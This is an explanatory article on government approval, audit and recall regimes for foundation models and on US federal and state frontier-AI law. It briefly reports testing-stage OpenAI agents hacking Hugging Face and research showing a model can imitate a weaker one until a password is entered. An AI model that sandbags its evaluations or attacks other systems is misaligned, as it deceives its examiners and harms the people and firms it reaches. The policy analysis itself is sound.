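# Jurisdictional Limits of Government Approval Regimes for Foundation Models

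## What it means for a government to approve a foundation model

A government approval regime for AI bars developers from releasing a model until a public authority has examined and approved it. Aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors already need such permission in the United States. For AI, the requirement would apply to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can serve many uses. The most capable of these are called frontier models. As of early December 2026, no US statute requires such approval, but a senator has just proposed a bill that would, and critics of the Trump administration argue that companies already need the White House's consent in practice.

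### From training to delivery

A developer begins with pretraining, which means feeding an enormous body of text through a neural network while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next fragment of text. Those numbers, called weights, are the model itself, in the sense that anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. According to figures in Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), leading models at the start of 2025 were trained on around 15 trillion fragments. Lawmakers usually measure training in compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk.

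Next the developer trains the model further on smaller, selected sets of examples so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Customers can often then train the model on their own material, which is called fine-tuning. Refusal training changes the model's weights, but other safeguards operate outside them: filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts for misuse. A filter is a separate program on a server, and the developer can change it in an afternoon.

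Users then get access to the model in one of two ways. In a hosted service, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may copy them.

An authority can withdraw a hosted model more completely than one released as open weights, because it needs to reach only the one or few companies that host it. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic pulled its Mythos and Fable models after the US Commerce Department put an export control order on the company in June 2026. Customers who had only rented access could no longer run them. With open weights, an authority can make the developer take down the download page and can punish local firms that keep offering the model, but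 existing copies keep working in every country they have reached. Those copies run without the developer's filters, which were never part of the download, and anyone who holds the weights can try to train away the model's refusals. An authority can therefore fully block an open-weight model only before publication, whereas it can still reverse its approval of a hosted model later, as long as nobody has stolen the weights.

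*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how US law would treat such controls, distinguishes three stages at which an authority could require approval: training, the release of weights, and access through an API. Requiring approval only for release would miss a good deal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that the company was still testing hacked another technology firm, Hugging Face, and a rule about public release would not have covered them.

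### Five instruments, sorted by what they can stop

Approval is one of several tools a government can use, and public debate often conflates them. Asking what a government could prevent with each one helps distinguish them.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the authority can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report safety plans, test results and incidents | Silence and false statements, but not the model |
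| Registration | Enter the model on an official list before offering it | A model that is missing from the list |
| Third-party audit | Let an outside examiner check the model or the company | Operation without a check; a failed check matters only if the law attaches a consequence to it |
| Approval before release | Wait for permission | Any release that the authority has not cleared |
| Recall after release | Withdraw or restrict a model when ordered to | Further supply, so far as the developer still controls it |

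Registration and audit requirements can amount to approval regimes. A registration office runs one if it may reject a filing because it objects to the model, and so does a government that bars release until an auditor has signed off.

The main difference between approval and recall is that a model the authority has not ruled on stays off the market under approval but stays on it under recall. Approval requires the developer to make the case for release, which in Mark and Scher's account takes extensive testing, threat modelling and analysis, while recall requires the government to find a reason to act. Approval therefore depends much more on the examiner. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

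Of the present regimes, US federal policy is the hardest to classify. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both interpret this as licensing in practice. A White House official denied it, telling CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government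 does not approve private companies' releases. Outsiders cannot check the denial against the rules because the administration finished its framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. The public record supports little more than the conclusion that the scheme is voluntary in law and that at least one release was held back at the government's request.

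Audits have entered federal policy through a promise by six companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September and have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

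*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that California and New York have disclosure rules for frontier developers and that Illinois adds a compulsory outside audit. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers do not need permission before releasing a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict or recall one already on the market. China has an approval regime if the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, is right that the Chinese government holds a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may output. The institute offers this description as a warning to Washington, characterising Chinese practice more than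 analysing Chinese law.

Congress could move the United States along the scale. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals on 4 December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards approval, since it would require approval before any advanced model is released. A recall provision appeared earlier in California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 and which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York had all dropped the idea, but it returned in Congress in July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them, and the original FRONTIER Act would let the commerce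 secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The executive probably could not make approval compulsory without Congress. Just Security, a journal of law and policy, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without a plausible basis in statute, and Mark and Scher likewise conclude that the authority must come from new legislation.

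### What the certificate would be about

A government approving a foundation model needs to specify what it is approving, which could plausibly be the weights, the weights together with their safeguards, or the developer's safety process. Aviation regulation makes a similar distinction between a product and the process behind it. The Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a separate production certificate, which Mark and Scher describe as permission to make duplicates of the approved design. The production certificate concerns the manufacturer's ability to keep producing the aircraft properly.

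A certificate for the weights is the most exact form of approval. An authority could record a digital fingerprint of the file, and anyone in any country could check whether a copy matched it. Any further training alters the file, however, so a certificate read literally would lapse after even trivial fine-tuning. Someone would have to decide how much change is too much. S.B. 1047 set a similar threshold for a related purpose, applying its duties to fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning compute cost at least $10 million. A threshold based on cost will miss cheap retraining that removes a model's refusals of harmful requests.

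A fingerprint of the weights will also miss changes that leave the weights alone. In an essay from early 2025, Caputo argues that rules tied to the scale of pretraining would become less effective as developers turned to "reasoning" methods, which use more computing power while the model is answering. The same concern applies to a certificate. An approved model that is given more time to work on each problem, or connected to tools that let it act on other computers, can do things that the examiners never saw, even though its fingerprint is unchanged. Caputo similarly criticizes the EU for choosing the word "model" at a time when systems and agents were becoming significant sources of risk.

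Certifying the weights together with their safeguards comes closer to covering the system people use. Such a certificate would go out of date whenever the developer loosened a filter, switched off monitoring or exempted a class of customers from a restriction. It could also go out of date without any change to the product, if someone found a reliable way around the filters and shared it. Since developers of hosted services can revise safeguards at any time, the authority would have to either re-examine the system constantly or permit a range of changes in advance. This kind of certificate makes little sense for open weights, because the filters and monitoring are not distributed with them.

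The remaining option is to certify the developer, based on how it tests models, who can halt a release, and what it does after an incident. One certificate could cover successive models, which is a large advantage when new versions appear every few weeks. It would expire if the company rewrote its procedures or stopped following them, or if a new model had capabilities the tests weren't designed to detect. State frontier laws and bills already focus on the developer, through published safety protocols that developers must generally review at least once a year. The White House accord does too, through internal standards and board reviews. But a sound process gives the public little information about any particular model, and a developer may not follow its written process. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive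 testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

The bills in Congress differ as much in what they would have examined as in how strict they are. MONITOR would require each advanced model to be cleared, with independent organisations doing the verification. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organisations would assess companies' practices. Legislators who say they favour "approval" may therefore want quite different things examined.

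### Approval stops at the border

An authority can approve a model only for its own territory, whatever the approval certifies. Approval lets a developer supply the model there, and refusal binds the people and companies that the authority's courts can reach. But the model can be in many places at once. Suppose a company in California serves a model from a data centre in Ireland to a user in Brazil, who uses it to attack a hospital in Japan. A Japanese refusal to certify the model might have kept it out of Japanese offices, but it would not have protected the hospital.

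Open weights make the mismatch worse. Once one country allows publication, people everywhere can obtain the weights, so the most permissive authority in effect decides for every country. A hosted service gives a stricter country more control, because the developer can turn away users who appear to be there or offer them a version with tighter safeguards. Either measure has drawbacks. The June 2026 order barred only people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone.

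Whether an approval is useful in another country depends partly on what it certifies. If it includes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a second authority could at least confirm that it had the same file the first one examined. Safeguards can vary from country to country, so an approval of the American filters does not cover the ones used in Europe. Other governments will accept the certification of a process only if they trust whoever inspected it.

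Much of the disagreement about approval is over how far these gaps can be closed. A more basic dispute is whether release should need permission at all, given what disclosure, audits and recall might achieve without it. People also disagree about whether a developer can keep different versions of one model for different jurisdictions, and whether a service can locate its users well enough to block those in certain places. In the United States, they dispute how far one state's law may reach into a company's conduct elsewhere, and whether Congress should preempt state rules on models altogether. Countries have not settled whose decision should count when one authority approves a set of weights and another refuses it.

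## Should a model need government approval before release?

Supporters of government approval believe the most capable models could do too much damage for developers alone to decide when to release them. Opponents expect the approval process to be slow and political, and doubt it would stop anyone from getting dangerous models. Others would let developers decide but offer legal protection to those that pass a private inspection.

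Americans often call government approval before release "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, recounts that in the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release. President Trump postponed signing an AI order that May, and Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, took this to be the end of the idea. The order he signed in June kept review voluntary, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that it also creates structures a compulsory regime could use.

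### The case for approval

The American system of drug approval grew out of a mass poisoning. In 1937 a company sold a liquid version of a common strep medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Salvador (2024) tells this story in *Certified Safe*, a detailed plan for approving frontier models, to argue that AI developers in 2024, like drug makers in the 1930s, could decide for themselves which tests to run. Mark and Scher add that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt that governments could recover from a comparable mistake with a system more intelligent than people.

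Salvador prefers approval to lighter rules for several reasons. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and a company that needs permission has to share what it knows. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe do not profit from the model, and lawsuits cannot correct this if the damages would bankrupt the company. Salvador wants the regulator involved before training starts because a thief could copy the weights, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, before the model is released. The regulator would also have few frontier models to examine, since few companies can afford to train one.

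Government approval before release has had backers inside the AI industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing system. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, welcomed news that the White House might set up a group to oversee testing before release. In a statement published by Hardin (2026), the institute called the move a recognition that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves.

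These proposals draw on aviation, drug and nuclear regulation. Aviation regulators check a design against a long list of specific requirements. Drug regulators follow a product from laboratory studies through clinical trials and formal review to monitoring after sale. Nuclear regulators require separate permissions to build and operate a reactor, as well as features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest AI equivalents for those features, such as isolating a model from outside networks and preventing its weights from leaking. The two nuclear permissions also fit AI fairly well, with training corresponding to construction and release to operation.

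### What the regulator would examine

Salvador borrows mainly from aviation. His scheme has five phases, and at the end of each one the developer needs clearance from a new federal agency to continue.

| Phase | What the developer supplies | What the regulator does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The amount of compute it plans to use | Reviews projects above 10²⁶ operations, and smaller ones with unusual features |
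| Before training | The design, training data, timetable, predicted capabilities, safety measures and data-centre security | Checks the predictions and protections, then authorises training |
| Training | Test results from versions saved along the way | Compares them with the predictions, and can pause the run |
| Showing compliance | Test results, with an argument for each safety requirement | Repeats a sample of the tests, then permits or refuses deployment |
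| After deployment | Incident reports and notice of changes | Tests and inspects again, and can suspend or revoke the certificate |

The most distinctive part of the scheme is that, before training, the developer must predict how well the model will perform at several points during the run, with a margin of error for each. It can base these estimates on scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. A developer that overestimates performance has to pay for security it does not need, and one that underestimates it risks a pause. For example, the regulator could stop the run if the model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve a lot more.

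During training, the regulator and the developer also write the requirements that the finished model must meet. In aviation, these requirements are precise. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions in addition to the standard code. Salvador wants AI requirements to be just as testable where possible, but he does not propose a list.

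The developer then runs the agreed tests, using methods that bring out the model's worst behaviour. The regulator gets full access to the model, repeats some of the tests without revealing in advance which ones, and may add its own private tests. If satisfied, it issues a document setting out where and how the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment would be illegal.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects governments to arrive at approval more gradually. At first, a company would only have to notify the government that it was planning a large training run. Later, it would also have to submit a risk assessment with a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, covering the capabilities and risks it expected, its information security, and its testing plans. Outside assessors might review this evidence. Eventually, the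 regulator would have to approve the run before it began, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

Belfield also proposes a separate decision at release, based on independent tests. A regulator that found the results unconvincing could demand more testing, stronger safeguards or further training. To catch undeclared runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Auditors would not learn what the chip was computing. Governments could enforce these rules by denying uncooperative companies access to large concentrations of advanced chips.

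The gradual route would give officials years of practice at reading risk assessments before they had to refuse anyone approval. But until preapproval is required, a government that objects to a risk assessment cannot veto the training run.

Salvador rates five obstacles to his own scheme as "deep", meaning that approval cannot succeed without significant further work. Nobody knows how to write a complete list of safety requirements, or how to prove that a model meets each one. A company might get approval for one model and then deploy another, or secretly use an unapproved model internally. The compute threshold will become less accurate, and the process may slow American developers too much.

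Developers might cheat on approval tests, and there are precedents in other industries. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion after US prosecutors charged it with fraud over its 737 MAX. AI developers may find it even easier to deceive an examiner, because researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password.

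The threshold may be a bigger problem, because it determines how much work the regulator has. Salvador chose 10²⁶ operations in 2024, when no known model had used that much. He cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with the capabilities the threshold implied would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. A regulator would then want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to catch efficient but dangerous models. Salvador also assumed that developers release a new generation every one or two years. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that by 2025 they were updating weights almost weekly. Salvador's proposal that the regulator rerun some of its tests after significant changes looks far more demanding at that pace.

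### The case against approval

*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, predicts that an approval agency would bring regulatory capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty. Capture means that the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Politicisation worries Londoño more than capture, because officials who can hold up a release can punish a company they dislike, along with its employees and investors. He thinks the temptation is especially strong with AI, since people use it to produce speech. Castro similarly thinks that Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have blocked all of the company's commercial releases.

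Castro also rejects the comparison with medicines. A drug acts physically on the body, whereas he sees a model as an information product, closer to software or publishing. American law generally punishes fraud or defamation after publication rather than requiring a licence beforehand. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. Regardless of how far the First Amendment would restrict the licensing of models, an agency that controls what models may say could suppress opinions as well as dangerous instructions.

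Delay is the most practical objection. Castro notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI companies develop models in months. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a medical treatment, because progress would slow across the whole economy. It adds that start-ups and university laboratories, unlike large companies, cannot afford the lawyers or withstand the delays.

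The aircraft figure probably overstates the problem. Salvador points out that most tests of a model, once built, take much less time than a flight test or a clinical trial. Drug review has also become faster, with the median time falling from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But 11 months would still be very long for a model that its developer expects to replace within the year, so the objection holds even if approval is several times faster than aircraft certification.

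Other critics doubt that approval would make anyone safer. AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, points out that developers with full access to their own models still cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. It concludes that a government certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security". This is a good argument against a certificate of general safety, but a weaker one against a certificate that records only that a model failed to help testers with a particular kind of attack. The argument applies equally to certificates from private bodies.

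Requiring approval only for release would also leave out internal use. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sees many of the most worrying risks there. In comments carried by Encode, she adds that extra barriers to release would prolong the period when only the companies have access. Salvador and Belfield would both involve the regulator before training, although Salvador counts secret internal use among the unsolved problems.

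Supporters can answer much of the complaint about favouritism by noting that Congress could make the regulator publish its criteria, decide by a deadline, give reasons, and defend its refusals in court. Londoño calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but he thinks a process set up by Congress would at least bring public reasoning, a chance to appeal and some predictability, all of which he finds missing from the White House's informal reviews. He wants Congress to create a regime limited to significant risks. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), likewise warns that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

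Drug law shows that deadlines are possible. The 1938 act gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, and reviewers now have six to ten months. But a deadline's usefulness depends on what happens when the regulator misses it. If the developer may then release the model, an understaffed agency will let some through unexamined. If the developer still has to wait, the deadline does not protect it much. Court review has a similar weakness, since a company that wins its case a year later may no longer want to sell the model. Published criteria also do little to restrain officials until someone works out what to measure. A good statute would therefore do more to prevent favouritism than to prevent delay.

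Castro would rather strengthen the Commerce Department's testing centre, keep its work with developers cooperative, and fix the insecure software that attackers already exploit. The government would then learn about dangerous models but could not stop developers from releasing them.

### Certification by choice

Ball agrees that frontier models need oversight beyond the ordinary law, but not that a single government regulator should provide it. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and other professions whose work AI threatens would all lobby such a regulator, he argues, and could use it to slow the technology or make it less useful. He also expects the government to be slow to adopt new tools and reluctant to fund the agency properly. His alternative works as follows:

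1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private certifiers, which must have technical and legal credibility and be independent of the industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants certification chooses a certifier, which checks that it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
4. A certified developer gains protection from tort claims, meaning civil lawsuits over injury or loss, when other people misuse its models.
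5. The certifier can withdraw that protection if the developer stops complying. The commission audits the certifiers in turn, and can revoke the licence of a negligent one.

A developer can release its models without certification, but it remains exposed to lawsuits. Ball compares the protection that certification provides to that of telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue merely because a criminal used the phone. He considers lawsuits a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses, since judges and juries without expertise would write the standards one case at a time.

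The protection does not cover recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, harm from the developer's own use of a model, or claims under other laws, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. Ball is also open to weaker versions. A legislature could cap the protection at, say, $500 million of property damage, or replace it with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

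The number of developers who would sign up depends on how much they fear being sued. If courts rarely hold them responsible for what users do, certification offers them little beyond a good reputation. If courts do hold them responsible, the protection is valuable to them, but it shifts losses to the people harmed. A hospital that loses money when a criminal misuses a certified model could sue only the criminal, who may be abroad or unable to pay.

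Ball designed the scheme so that either Congress or the states could adopt it. He expects the certifiers to operate across state lines, so a developer could meet one set of standards and use the certificate in every participating state. This would prevent technical requirements from varying between states only if the states licensed the same certifiers. Liability would still vary because tort law is mostly state law, and protection in California would not necessarily help a developer facing a claim under Texas law. Ball acknowledges the difficulty and says he would prefer a federal statute, partly because some states might otherwise offer the protection while others did not.

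Under Ball's proposal, if a lax certifier lets one company cause serious harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and every other company it certified loses protection too. This is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier, since careful companies would have a reason to avoid one with low standards.

The threat of losing its licence might work against a small, disreputable certifier. It seems less convincing against one that several of the largest developers use, because revoking that licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might well hesitate. The penalty also comes after the harm. Because there are so few frontier developers, a certifier that lost one customer could lose a large share of its business, which gives it a reason to be accommodating well before any harm occurs. Ball suggests safeguards such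 as making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many can come from the industry. These would reduce personal conflicts of interest but not the certifier's need for customers. The commission would probably have to rely mainly on its routine audits, which would require some of the same expertise that Ball doubts the government can maintain.

California legislators considered a version of the idea in 2025 with SB 813. Under the bill, the state would designate private certifiers, and developers they certified would gain a defence in injury lawsuits. It had not become law by the end of that year.

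### What each side assumes about borders

Salvador thinks state-by-state approval is unlikely to work and calls for federal legislation. His scheme depends on American companies staying ahead. While they do, an American regulator can control the release of the most capable models in the world, and strict security can stop foreign governments from stealing them. If a foreign company catches up, the regulator can delay only the American companies' models.

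Belfield proposes an international agency rather than relying on one country's lead. The agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would set common standards and check that countries follow them. Countries without a regime certified by the agency could not import advanced chips. The plan assumes that frontier training will continue to need huge concentrations of scarce hardware. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed that need.

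Castro assumes that any national approval regime will fail because it applies only within its own borders. Other countries will keep producing frontier models, some with open weights, and determined criminals will turn to those, just as they can get encryption elsewhere when a government restricts the mainstream American providers. The argument is strong if foreign models are about as capable as those the regulator holds back. If they are some months behind, approval could still allow time to repair vulnerable software, which Castro wants governments to do anyway.

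Ball expects private certifiers to operate across national borders more easily than governments can, and he hopes other countries will copy a system that works. A certifier could apply the same standards in London and San Francisco. But a legislature grants the protection from lawsuits that comes with certification, so a developer would have a reason to seek certification only where local law rewarded it.

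## The case for national model rules and the case for state ones

The border problem also arises inside the United States, where each of the 50 states can regulate a model that a company trains once and offers everywhere. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. Whether states should regulate AI depends partly on the kind of rule. Model-level rules govern how a developer trains, tests or releases a model, whatever people later use it for. Use-level rules govern what people and firms do with AI, such as screening job applicants. Even some strong supporters of national regulation would leave many use-level rules to the states.

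### The argument for leaving models to Congress

Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, made the case for national rules in a statement to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), and in an essay, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. He begins with the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced. Under the Articles, large states exploited their neighbours; New York, for instance, charged fees to every vessel that passed through its waters. In Frazier's reading, the founders responded by giving the federal government sole charge of matters on which the country's economic and political stability depends, and leaving local concerns to the states.

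He considers frontier models a national matter because they make biological weapons easier to create while defences have not kept up, and because he expects the country that leads in AI to shape the future. He also argues that states may not step in when Congress does nothing, because a national subject stays national even while the national government ignores it.

Frazier then argues that a state's authority ends at its border, however large the state. Virginia had about a fifth of the American population at the founding but no more right than Delaware to steer national affairs. He accepts that some spillover is unavoidable. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court let stand a California law that restricts the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions. A farmer can build new pens for the Californian market and still sell pork, but Frazier says a model trained to meet one state's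 rules is a different model. He puts the cost of training two versions at around a billion dollars and thinks no developer could afford 50. A developer would therefore change its only model to meet that state's rules, and the rest of the country would get the same model.

Frazier also objects on grounds of consent, because people in Texas cannot vote out a legislator in Sacramento who delays or alters the model they use. California's emissions rules already affect people elsewhere, but he considers AI a more serious case because a delay could deprive them of improvements in education, healthcare and transport.

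Parts of this argument support different policies. The danger of biological weapons is a reason to have national rules, while the race with other countries is, for Frazier, a reason not to slow developers down. If Congress passes nothing, exclusive federal authority leaves the country with no binding rules on frontier models. The strength of the argument from consent also depends on what a state requires. A Californian order to retrain or withhold a model would change what a Texan can use, but a duty to publish a safety plan would barely affect the Texan, and Frazier would let states require disclosure in specific contexts. His case is therefore much stronger against state approval of models than against state disclosure requirements.

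Businesses tend to make a more practical complaint. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned at a December panel that states could define AI products differently and that compliance costs might drive some services out of some states. He cited online safety law as an example of a real conflict, where companies must verify users' ages but may not collect or keep some of the information needed to do so.

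### The argument for letting states act

Defenders of state law won a recent victory in the Senate. An early version of the 2025 federal budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing any law on AI models or systems for ten years, but the Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1. It would have been an extreme case of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because the bill put nothing in place of the rules it removed. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) argues that the provision would have given up one of the main advantages of a federation, which is that states can test responses to new problems.

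Hung adds that state legislators were responding to residents' complaints. Tennessee protected performers from having their voices cloned. North Dakota barred insurers and others from using AI to deny health care unless a licensed physician intervenes, and Utah protected users of mental health chatbots. About half the states have limited deceptive AI in elections. A ten-year ban would have withdrawn these protections just as they were beginning to work.

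This is good evidence against a blanket ban, but it does little to show that states should regulate models. Nearly all of Hung's examples are rules on how models are used, which Frazier would mostly leave to the states too. A state legislator can learn about a denied insurance claim from the constituent who made it, but is unlikely to learn from constituents that a model has become able to help design a pathogen.

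State politicians who want model-level rules usually argue instead that somebody has to make them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can build on. He would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Yet under his own bill, which he withdrew earlier in 2026 and plans to bring back, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public, report incidents and shield whistleblowers. California imposes the same kinds of duties on frontier developers to prevent catastrophes.

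The two positions are compatible if the state law is a stopgap. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and he opposed even a three-year pause on state legislation because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Illinois state representative Daniel Didech would prefer strong federal regulation of catastrophic risk to 50 state laws, but he thinks federal inaction has left states no choice, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Governor Pritzker also wants federal rules, provided they build on what Illinois and other states have done and do not override it.

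Frazier, Fiefia and Didech would all have Congress deal with catastrophic risk, but they disagree about what states should do until it acts. Frazier thinks congressional silence gives states no authority they would otherwise lack, while Didech thinks it is the reason for states to legislate. Didech's position seems more sensible as long as state rules place little burden on people elsewhere, since a modest but unnecessary rule does less damage than having no rule during a catastrophe. His position gets harder to defend as state rules become more demanding.

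States can also correct their mistakes without waiting for Congress. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI statute, a use-level law on decisions that matter to people's lives. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes how the state repealed and replaced it in May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to take effect. The new version drops the annual impact assessment and the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it applies to decisions from January 2027. Colorado corrected its law quickly, but had no results to learn from because the original never took effect. Some companies had already built compliance programmes around it.

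### What California, New York and Illinois have enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

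The texts share most of their definitions, often word for word. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

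The main duties are also the same. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, secure unreleased weights and decide whether to deploy a model. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and publish a report summarising their risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers owe a shorter report, and developers of any size must report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

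| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Every year, for large developers |
| Filing needed to operate in the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
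| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general enforces the main duties in each state, and in Illinois only the attorney general can do so (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue, since even $3 million is 0.6 per cent of the $500 million at which a developer counts as large. California and New York apply these penalties only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its reporting duties faces no fine under those provisions.

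The statutes differ more in how they connect a developer to the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The phrase "in part" makes this very broad. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the act covers a California company that offers a model to customers in Buffalo, even if the company trained the model in Texas and runs it in Virginia. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has similar wording in its filing requirement.

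SB 53 has no equivalent. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Read literally, the definition covers a company with no office, computer or customer in California. The omission matters little to the largest American developers, which are mostly based in the state, but it could matter to a foreign developer or to a court deciding how far a state's authority extends.

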